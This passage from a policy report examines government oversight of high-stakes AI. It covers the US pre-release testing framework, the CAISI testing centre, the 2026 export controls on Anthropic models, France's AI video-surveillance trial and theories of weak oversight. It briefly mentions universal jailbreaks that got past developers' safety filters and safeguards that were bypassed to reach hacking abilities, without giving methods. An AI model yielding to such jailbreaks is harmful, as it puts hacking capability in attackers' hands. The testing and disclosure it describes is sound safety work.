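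The order does little about internal deployment. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the government sees it, or indefinitely if it never plans to release the model. A developer may ask earlier whether a model qualifies but doesn't have to. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that is exceptional at AI research but less capable at hacking.

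The departments finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August, a White House official told Semafor. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on 4 August, just before officials were due to brief them. The public has learned little since:

- On 10 September, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
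- Days later, the government gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".
- Despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September, the administration refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.
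- Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported on 6 October that two senators had asked how much influence the industry had on it.

The government has also gone beyond the text of the order. In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor, which called the new reviews "nominally voluntary". The same month, a White House directive led Anthropic to disable a new model, PBS reported.

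### The federal testing centre

Before the order, the federal government's main public tester of AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. It worked with American developers and published findings, including serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The centre has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal had reported in June that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop. Republican senator Ted Budd then wrote to Cairncross and another White House official, asking that the centre be free to publish again. In the letter, included in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing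 Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he welcomed the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help researchers and warn businesses about unsafe products.

Some public work continues through the centre's partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, in October. Agencies can use it to test models, but it does not replace the centre's reports on how particular models performed.

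The centre's independence has also weakened. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre fired one director within days of hiring him in April, lost his replacement a few months later and has had only an acting director since. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has a budget of $10 million a year.

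Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times as much money. Like the American body, it tests models before release and depends on developers' consent, but Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies access to unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and the testers found ways around the filters, including "universal jailbreaks" that work on many kinds of request. The companies fixed the weaknesses and published accounts of the work in 2025. Governments can therefore test in private and still let the public learn something about the results.

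### Secret tests and the four powers

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. The NSA knows attack methods it cannot publish, and a detailed report on what a model can break into would help criminals choose their tools. Developers could also train their models to do well on a public benchmark. If companies cooperate, the government may now understand the cyber abilities of new models better than it did before June.

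But the order strengthens closed scrutiny less than the secrecy suggests. Of the four powers, it clearly gives the NSA only the power to judge models by a standard. The NSA can know about and see the models that developers volunteer, but it has no formal power to stop any of them. The request to OpenAI suggests that the White House has some informal power over releases, but no published rule governs when it may use that power. Limiting a release also leaves the model running inside the company, where it can still be used to develop its successor.

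The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and the NSA may also want to use the models it judges. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, since they have secure facilities and take no money from the models' developers. These centres would be less independent of the Pentagon, which contracts with them and includes the NSA. The Brennan Center doubts that the agencies have enough skilled staff, and says that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead the work.

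The loss of public scrutiny is easier to establish, because the testing centre's reports have stopped and the framework is unpublished. Outside researchers can't correct the government's mistakes, and customers can't use its findings. Secret testing may have made up for this loss, but no public case so far shows the NSA finding a serious fault and a developer fixing it.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary pact with the White House that calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Auditors with access to internal models could check much of what the quarterly summaries leave out. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

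## Emergency powers and urgent deployment

Secrecy keeps outsiders from learning about a decision. Urgency can keep them from influencing it, even if they know all about it.

An emergency power lets someone act with fewer checks than usual because a situation is declared or claimed to be urgent. It can change who decides, how fast they may act, how much evidence they need and when anyone else may object. Suppose a regulator wants to ban a dangerous heater. Normally it might publish a proposal and its test results, hear from the manufacturer and then decide. With an emergency power, one official might ban the heater after a phone call, and the manufacturer could object only afterwards. If heaters are catching fire, it is right to act before hearing objections. But even a widely publicized ban could rest on evidence that nobody outside the agency has checked.

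### The main American laws

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency must name the laws he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Each house of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

Congress lost much of its control over emergencies in 1983. The original act let the two houses end an emergency by their own vote, but the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so it usually needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. It voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency at the southern border, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions. It was able to end the Covid emergency in 2023 because President Biden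 signed the resolution. Congress has mostly ignored the six-monthly reviews, and emergencies continue without them. Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad can block many dealings with foreigners. Biden used the act in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Presidents also used it to keep export controls in force for most of the time between 2001 and 2018, after Congress had let the underlying export law lapse. Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they do rule on what the act allows. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it does not authorise tariffs.

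Most of the powers in the Defense Production Act of 1950 do not require a declared emergency. The act lets the president collect information about industry and make companies fill government orders first. In an October 2023 executive order, Biden used the power to collect information to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, including the results of safety tests. For most models, the reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to collect these reports every quarter, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

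The Defense Production Act, written for the Korean War, briefly helped the government learn about unreleased models, which regulators otherwise struggle to do. Critics doubted that Congress had meant the act for AI safety, and a new president could end the reporting with a signature. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the same act for nearly the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits.

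Urgency also changes how agencies buy AI. An agency can limit competition if its need is of such "unusual and compelling urgency" that delay would seriously injure the government. It must still approach as many suppliers as practicable, and it cannot cite its own poor planning as the reason. But it can write its justification after awarding the contract, and normally has 30 days after the award to publish it. If a losing bidder protests, the agency can continue the contract by making a written finding of urgency. Contracts awarded this way are supposed to last no more than a year unless the head of the agency approves a longer period. But staff can come to depend on a system within a year, and a competitor must then argue for replacing something they use every day.

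### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump ordered a voluntary process for testing new models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two such models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

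The reported reason was a jailbreak. Another American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026). It considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest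 AI models*, 2026).

An outsider could not easily tell who was right. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department does not publish these letters, which it has often sent to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) was written when lawyers had little more than press reports to work from. It identified the right statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but pointed to the department's power over exports linked to weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick had cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence.

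This was not a national emergency in the legal sense, since Lutnick did not rely on a presidential declaration. It was an emergency power in the broader sense, because one official could act at once, by letter, on evidence that he did not have to publish. He also stretched the usual law in several directions, which Mayer Brown's analysis sets out:

| Question | Earlier position | June letter |
|---|---|---|
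| What does the control cover? | At most a model's weights or source code | The model itself |
| What counts as an export? | Handing over technology or code, but not letting someone use software remotely | Remote use too |
| Whom does the military-intelligence rule affect? | Users linked to certain countries, such as China and Russia | Every foreign national, whatever their country or purpose |

The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 explaining that remote access to cloud software was generally not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. But Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

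Restricting access by nationality was an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could also use one. Lutnick probably chose that restriction because export law is about foreigners. Under the letter, Anthropic's American staff could therefore keep using the models inside the company, and the public lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

There were few legal ways to challenge the letter. The 2018 statute exempts export-control decisions from the law people usually use to sue federal agencies, though a challenger can still argue that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. Anthropic itself tried to settle the matter with the government.

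On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days, and no court had ruled on them.

The government had shown that it could stop the public release of a frontier model within hours, which no American AI law lets a regulator do. That is a large increase in control over AI companies. But nobody independent of the department had to agree that the jailbreak was serious, that Anthropic's models were worse than its competitors' or that a worldwide restriction was the right response. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic because of its dispute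 with the Pentagon. The department could have addressed that suspicion by explaining publicly what the threat was, how to fix it and whether other models had the same weakness. An explanation would not have delayed anything once the models were offline.

### France's Olympic surveillance trial

An expiry date is the usual safeguard against an exceptional measure becoming permanent. France's law allowing AI to analyse surveillance video is a good test of this safeguard because it had both an expiry date and a compulsory evaluation. Legislators had time to design these provisions well, since the law was a temporary exception for a planned event rather than a response to a sudden emergency.

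The law of May 2023 let software watch camera images in real time and alert staff to eight kinds of event, such as a person entering a forbidden area or a bag left unattended. It came with several limits:

- The authorities could use the software only to protect large sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people.
- Facial recognition was banned.
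- Officials had to authorise each use, and people had to supervise the software.
- The trial ended on 31 March 2025, and Parliament was to receive an evaluation three months before that.

A committee with an independent chair carried out the evaluation. Half of it consisted of legislators, a mayor and experts in data protection, technology and civil liberties, and the other half represented the software's users, including the police and the Paris transport companies. The official who chaired the trial's steering committee could also sit in the users' half.

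The committee's report, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), contains unusually detailed results. The figures from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, for the Olympic Games were:

| Event | Alerts | False alerts | Alerts of practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 324 | 11 |
| Dense crowd | 346 | 41 | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 2 |

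Most of the alerts about forbidden areas and crowds were correct, but only 14 of the 2,085 alerts in the table were useful, or about one in 150. Correct alerts can easily be useless, as when the railway company SNCF correctly detected 102 abandoned objects during the Games and 81 of them were cleaning equipment. The software also sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects.

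At the Cannes film festival, a different company's software raised 37,194 alarms, none of which required anyone to go to the scene, though it improved in later tests. The Paris police did better at the Paralympics, where 55 of 431 alerts led the control room to act. Detection of fires and people who had fallen was very poor. Overall, the committee found that the software alone had led to extremely few interventions. It found no breach of the law or of civil liberties, but warned that people could get used to this kind of surveillance.

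The committee had less access and time than the law's design suggests. It started work after the government had chosen the suppliers, and had about nine months. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics and did not tell the committee about some sites in time. The Games were also a poor test, because so many officers were deployed that cameras mattered less than usual. The committee declined to say whether the trial should continue, which it considered a political decision.

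### How the trial reached 2030

The power lapsed at first because of a drafting mistake, not because anyone had decided that the results were too weak. Parliament had voted to extend it in a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, struck out the extension because it was unrelated to the original bill.

The government tried again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. On 5 February 2026 Parliament reopened the trial until the end of 2027, with another evaluation due by 30 September that year. Six weeks later, the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws, gave its opinion on a new bill that would run the trial until the end of 2030 and widen its scope. Its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026) observes that France keeps adopting police measures for exceptional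 reasons and later making them permanent or extending them to other threats. It nevertheless finds no constitutional obstacle to extending the trial and expects the extra time to allow a better evaluation.

Supporters and opponents of extending the trial could both cite its weak results. The Sénat concluded in its own review in February 2025 that the evidence was too thin to justify either keeping or abandoning the technology, and leaned towards an extension. Socialist members of the Assemblée nationale later argued that the results were already known and that the trial should end in 2027 as planned. A government amendment there to restore the 2030 end date would also have moved the deadline for the next evaluation from 2027 to 2030.

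Parliament adopted the new law in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The trial now runs until 2030 and covers buildings and public places at particular risk, as well as events, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a campaign group that opposes the technology. The interior minister decides which places are on the list. An authorisation for such a place can last up to three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat lasts. In September, the list and the future of the evaluation committee were still unknown.

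La Quadrature du Net fears that surveillance in some places will become nearly permanent. Whether it does depends on the minister's list and on how strictly officials judge each renewal. They have already applied the earlier test loosely enough to cover Taylor Swift concerts. But facial recognition is still banned, and the software is still allowed to detect only the listed kinds of event.

### What makes an expiry date work

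The most important detail of an expiry clause is who has to act for the power to continue:

| Power | What keeps it going | Does an independent evaluation have to come first? |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergency | The president publishes a yearly notice | No |
| Defense Production Act | Congress renews most of the act every few years | No |
| Urgent US contract beyond one year | The head of the buying agency approves it | No |
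| Commerce Department's June letter | Nothing; the department has to lift it | No |
| French video trial | Parliament passes a new law | Yes in the original law, but Parliament can move the date |

If the people using a power can renew it themselves, its expiry date is little more than a formality. A legislature is a better check because its members have to vote in public and someone has to defend the measure. In France, that requirement left the police without the power for months. However, a legislature can renew a law out of habit, and the government may put the renewal in a large bill that legislators want to pass for other reasons.

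In 2025 French legislators had the committee's figures before the government asked for more time. But in 2026 they extended and widened the trial more than a year before the next evaluation was due, without any new results from it. A member of the Assemblée nationale's law committee had supported the earlier, shorter extension because the first trial had been rushed, but added that an experiment should not go on forever.

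The French law also never specified what result would count as failure. If it had required, for example, one useful alert in 20, RATP's figures would have been a clear reason to stop or at least to drop some uses. Without a threshold, legislators could treat poor results as a reason to collect more data. That was a fair reason to repeat the trial, since the Olympics were unusual and the operators had only about four months to adjust the software beforehand. But the case for adding new places was much weaker, because doing so will make the next results harder to compare with the first.

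Reviews after the fact have a different weakness, because the government's action may end before anyone reviews it. American courts generally will not decide a dispute that has ended, although they make an exception for short-lived actions that the government is likely to repeat against the same party. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, the government gained a reason to ask the court to dismiss the customer's lawsuit. Unless a court or Congress rejects Lutnick's reading of export law, the department can rely on it again in another letter.

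## Why scrutiny weakens as stakes rise: the explanations

Legislators and judges could limit the exemptions, secret contracts, company secrecy and emergency powers that keep outsiders from scrutinizing high-stakes AI, but they mostly don't. Political scientists and lawyers have offered at least seven explanations. Several could be true at once, so it helps to identify what each one predicts that the others don't.

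### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named two ways Congress oversees agencies, police patrols and fire alarms. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies or holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, they rely on others to report problems, and set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

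Legislators prefer to wait for complaints ("fire alarms") because the people who complain do most of the work of finding problems, and a legislator who helps them can take the credit. When legislators look for problems themselves ("police patrols"), they spend time on many decisions that bother nobody. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress was doing oversight with less effort rather than neglecting it.

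Their argument depends on someone being able to raise the alarm. According to Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process*, people need access to information, standing to sue, and help in acting together. A family whose benefits stop gets a letter and can call its representative, but a family abroad whose house an army bombs because software misread a photograph may never learn that software was involved, and it has no representative in Congress.

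The history of American intelligence agencies fits this account. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) describes how Congress left the CIA largely alone for nearly three decades. When the agency's director tried to tell Senator John Stennis about operations abroad in 1973, Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" In late 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on people inside the United States. Investigators then found assassination plots, illegal mail opening and files on more than a million Americans. *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* (Johnson, 2004) treats this record as evidence against the optimistic view that Congress keeps agencies accountable. The record does weaken that view, but it supports the proposed mechanism, because Congress acted once the Times report had raised the alarm.

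Two findings fit this explanation less well. Johnson reports that the political scientist Joel Aberbach found more patrols than alarms in domestic policy, because voters had begun to reward legislators for fixing existing programmes. So legislators will patrol if they can claim credit for it. Alarms can also have little effect. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (Slick, 2018) notes that Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance were front-page news for months but led to only a modest response from Congress.

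### Few votes and years of learning

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart puts more of the blame on legislators' own incentives. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Foreign Affairs held 104. These counts are a rough measure of oversight because they leave out phone calls between staff and cases where an official drops a bad plan for fear of a hearing.

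Overseeing intelligence agencies wins members of Congress few votes. Iowa's farmers reward senators who learn about farm policy, but no state has a comparable bloc of voters who care about intelligence, and members of the intelligence committees can't tell their constituents much about their work. The subject also takes years to learn. In the 2009–2010 Congress, only 2 of the 535 members had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that learning the basics took up half of a member's eight-year term.

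Congress made this worse by limiting how long members could serve on the intelligence committees. The House has had term limits since 1977, and the Senate had them until 2005. Supporters say the limits stop members from growing too close to the agencies, but Congress never applied that reasoning to the armed services committees. Zegart thinks the limits last because they let members move on to committees that do more for their voters.

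She also imagines a world without secrecy, in which officials brief Congress fully and at once. She expects this would hardly improve oversight, because members would still lack the knowledge to ask good questions and the budgetary power to punish officials for bad answers. She probably underrates journalists, rival companies and campaigners, who would see the same information and could ask some of the questions that members would miss and make some voters care.

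### Experts who control the secrets

Officials usually know more about their work than the people who oversee them. The sociologist Max Weber observed early in the twentieth century that officials increase this advantage by keeping what they know secret. In national security, the agency that runs a system often also decides what to classify.

Political scientists disagree about how much it matters that officials know more than the legislators overseeing them. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically and another that trusts oversight to prevent it. A legislator doesn't need to be an expert if a second expert, with different interests, can challenge the first. Farm groups regularly challenge the Agriculture Department in this way, but classification shuts out most of the people who could challenge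 an intelligence agency.

AI widens the gap. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews Ashley Deeks's book on secrecy and AI. Deeks expects government lawyers to struggle to trace the data behind a security agency's algorithms, especially when a contractor trained them. Legislators may not learn that an AI tool helped write an intelligence report or contributed to a failed strike, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

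### Why courts turn cases away

Anyone who sues the US government must have standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. People who suspect secret surveillance have trouble proving that it affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad. They argued that the government was likely to intercept their calls with such people. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending".

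Snowden's leaks began less than four months later and included an order for the phone records of Verizon customers. The order gave the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, the evidence it had lacked to show that the NSA had its records. A federal appeals court let it sue over that separate programme and in 2015 found the programme unlawful.

Even plaintiffs with standing can be denied evidence under the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold material whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern doctrine in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. A bomber testing secret equipment had crashed, and the widows of three civilians on board wanted the accident report. The Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures. The families argued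 that it had contained no real secrets, but courts declined to reopen the case.

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, judges can review some of this material, namely surveillance records, behind closed doors, as SCOTUSblog explains. Muslims who said the FBI had illegally spied on them persuaded an appeals court that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in March 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022). The Court did not decide whether the FBI's evidence was privileged, but the government can still invoke the privilege in cases where a closed procedure exists.

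### Product law, rivalry and influence

Kwon and Casper argue that internal AI models can escape scrutiny because duties under product law start with a sale. This does not explain the weak oversight of military AI, which the Pentagon often buys. Legislators can also impose duties before a sale. For example, drug companies must give the FDA their trial protocols before they test a new drug on people.

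Another explanation is rivalry between states. A government that believes an enemy will gain from any delay sees a month of testing as a certain loss and a fault in the system as only a possible one. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI race with China has lowered the safety standard people expect of military AI. They doubt that the race is real, but the explanation holds either way. Deeks suspects that bipartisan agreement on beating China weakens Congress's interest in oversight.

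Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the Cold War, when Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial reactors, helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed the risks people accept in daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure risks and leave others to decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both.

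That objection leads to the last explanation, which is that the people who run the most powerful systems help write the rules for them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want. Government agencies can also get the oversight they want. Zegart reports that the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department kept GAO from auditing the CIA for more than 40 years, although some GAO staff held the necessary clearances. Deeks finds that the only substantive rules on the executive branch's use of national security AI are those it has imposed on itself.

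These explanations predict different things:

| Main cause | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Alarms fail | Scrutiny depends on what affected people can notice, and it jumps after a leak |
| Few votes, slow learning | Overseers who already have access make little use of it, and disclosure changes little |
| Product law | Scrutiny starts with a sale, however high or low the stakes |
| Expertise and classification | Scrutiny improves when overseers get independent experts with access |
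| Court rules | Looser rules on standing and secrecy bring more scrutiny, even if legislators stay idle |
| Rivalry | Scrutiny of visible systems weakens too, and recovers when the rivalry eases |
| Influence over rules | Powerful operators win exemptions even for systems that everyone can see |

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how an overseer could sensibly ignore the most dangerous system. Suppose the overseer's gain from looking is the chance of finding a fault, times the chance of being able to act on it, times its importance, minus the cost of looking:

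| System | Chance of finding a fault | Chance of acting | Importance | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer tool | 0.3 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 17 |
| Secret system | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 40 | −25 |
| Secret system, closed forum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 40 | 50 |

The secret system is ten times as important as the consumer tool, but the overseer loses by examining it when the chance of acting is only 0.05. The overseer breaks even when that chance reaches about 0.13. A closed forum, such as a court or committee that can hear secret evidence and order a change, raises it to 0.3 and makes the secret system the better target.

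Given these numbers, other remedies would help less. If inspecting the secret system cost nothing, the gain would be 15, below the 17 from the consumer tool. If the overseer were certain to find a fault, the gain would be only 10. More inspectors or better experts would therefore achieve little unless someone could act on what they found.

The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice to end a secret satellite programme whose cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The satellites could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. According to Zegart, the appropriations committees, which control the money, overruled the Intelligence Committee.

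The model leaves open whose idea of importance counts, and a legislator seeking re-election may care very little about a fault that matters enormously to foreign civilians. In the model, an inspection that finds nothing is wasted, although the prospect of inspection can make operators more careful. It can also make them too careful. Prendergast, in *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, found that Los Angeles police officers seem to have responded to closer oversight by doing less to fight crime. The model also has only one overseer, whereas several overseers may each leave the work to the others. And operators can respond by hiding more, which would lower the chance of finding a fault just as the chance of acting on it rose.

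### Nuclear power and aviation

A reactor or an airliner can kill hundreds of people in one accident, yet regulators inspect both closely. A good explanation of why scrutiny weakens as stakes rise has to account for these cases. Kwon and Casper point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, with real-time access to monitoring data.

The alarm explanation fits aviation and nuclear power well. Nobody can hide an airliner crash for long, and people outside a nuclear plant can measure radiation. In 1986 workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. But alarms can't be the full explanation, because Congress required licences for commercial reactors in 1954, before the United States had any. The bombing of Hiroshima may already have caused enough alarm to prompt that requirement.

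Product law works badly for AI systems that a company uses but doesn't sell. Legislators can instead attach duties to using a dangerous machine, as they do when they require a power company to hold a licence to run its reactor, even though it doesn't sell the reactor to anyone.

Reactors and aircraft are also hard to understand, and regulators manage by hiring engineers. Oversight suffers when they depend on the manufacturer's engineers instead. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not fully explain the plane's new flight-control software to the agency. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Relying on a company's own experts can make oversight fail even in a very public industry, though the crashes did lead regulators around the world to ground the plane.

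The history of nuclear regulation gives mixed evidence on whether rivalry and industry influence weaken scrutiny. The United States licensed and inspected reactors throughout the Cold War, so rivalry did not prevent scrutiny. However, until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the agency partly because critics thought it was too soft on the industry. Khlaaf and Myers West describe the period as more democratic than it was.

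The most useful comparison is between civilian and military versions of the same technology. The government's nuclear weapons plants handled materials similar to those in civilian plants, but for decades the agency that ran them also set and enforced their safety rules, largely in secret. The plants badly contaminated land and water at sites such as Hanford, in Washington state. In aviation, the Air Force withheld its accident report from the widows in *Reynolds* at a time when a civilian board was routinely publishing its findings on airline crashes. In both cases the physics and the danger were much the same as on the civilian side, but outsiders saw far less of the military side.

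This comparison can't separate the effects of secrecy from those of influence, because the weapons plants were hidden from the public and the agency running them also wrote its own rules.

### What survives the tests

Failed alarms and control over secrets explain the most. They explain both the close inspection of airliners and reactors and the long neglect of CIA oversight. They also explain part of why courts provide weak oversight, since people lack standing mostly when they can't find out what happened to them. The state-secrets privilege is a separate obstacle, because it can end a case after the plaintiffs have learned a great deal.

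Zegart's explanation is needed to account for weak scrutiny by overseers who already have access. A committee staff member told her that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material available to them. Neither secrecy nor the courts stopped the rest. Congress's mild response to Snowden's disclosures also fits her account, although the ruling on phone records shows that disclosure can matter a lot outside Congress. Product law can explain weak scrutiny only of models that companies keep to themselves.

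The evidence can't show how much rivalry with China weakens oversight. Governments began treating AI as a contest with China at about the same time as they began using it widely in secret work, so the effects of rivalry and secrecy are hard to separate. Rivalry can also lead to more control, as when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 partly over fears about foreign military intelligence. The influence of agencies and companies over their own oversight is also hard to test, because almost any exemption can be taken as proof of it. GAO's long exclusion from the CIA is good evidence of such influence, since the agencies openly asked for it. But Anthropic's treatment in 2026 shows that a leading AI developer doesn't always get the rules it wants.

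No one has shown that better incentives would make legislators actively monitor secret AI, either. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The committee could then question the officials who had reviewed the weapon. Responding to a dated notice should suit busy legislators better than an open-ended duty to search. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of whether such questioning would keep officials honest in a classified setting, and they leave open whether legislators would do the work.

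## Whether secret and urgent uses should have lighter outside scrutiny

Legislators and judges may neglect secret AI for poor reasons and still be right to leave most of it alone. The case for lighter outside scrutiny has five premises, each with serious defenders:

1. Publication helps adversaries. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, ordered a classified annex for "sensitive national security issues".
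2. Every added reviewer is a risk of leaks. In 1776 Benjamin Franklin and Robert Morris hid news of French aid from the Continental Congress, which they said had "too many members to keep secrets".
3. Delay can cost lives. Hegseth issued guidance in November to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that destroy drones, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.
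4. Internal review is already strict. A Pentagon article on the website of DoD ManTech says every weapon needs extensive testing and review, and that autonomous ones need "something more".
5. Elected officials and commanders should decide. In NSPM-11, President Trump traces public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process.

### Publication and leaks

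Governments classify facts that would plainly help an enemy, such as the kinds of camouflage that fool a target-recognition program, but they also classify a great deal that would not. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports on a memo in which the Pentagon itself blames outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission.

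A defender of secrecy can reply that bad procedures don't make any particular test result safe to publish, and that an enemy can combine details that look harmless separately. These are good reasons for caution about publishing results, but weaker reasons to hide test methods. NSPM-11 orders agencies to write standard methods and allows some of them to be published. Publishing the methods would let readers judge whether a test was demanding without learning how any system performed, although an enemy could also look for what the test missed.

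Insiders cause many leaks. Snowden, for example, was a contractor with access to the NSA's systems. In March 2025 a journalist read the timing of American air strikes on Yemen before they happened, because the national security adviser had added him to a group chat by mistake. If five reviewers join a programme with 500 cleared staff, the number of people who could leak its secrets rises by 1%.

That figure understates the risk if each reviewer inspects 20 programmes, since one disloyal reviewer could then expose all 20. A legislator may also have political reasons to leak that an engineer lacks. These are reasons to have few reviewers and to limit what each can see or take away. They would be reasons to have no reviewers only if the review was worth very little.

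### The cost of delay

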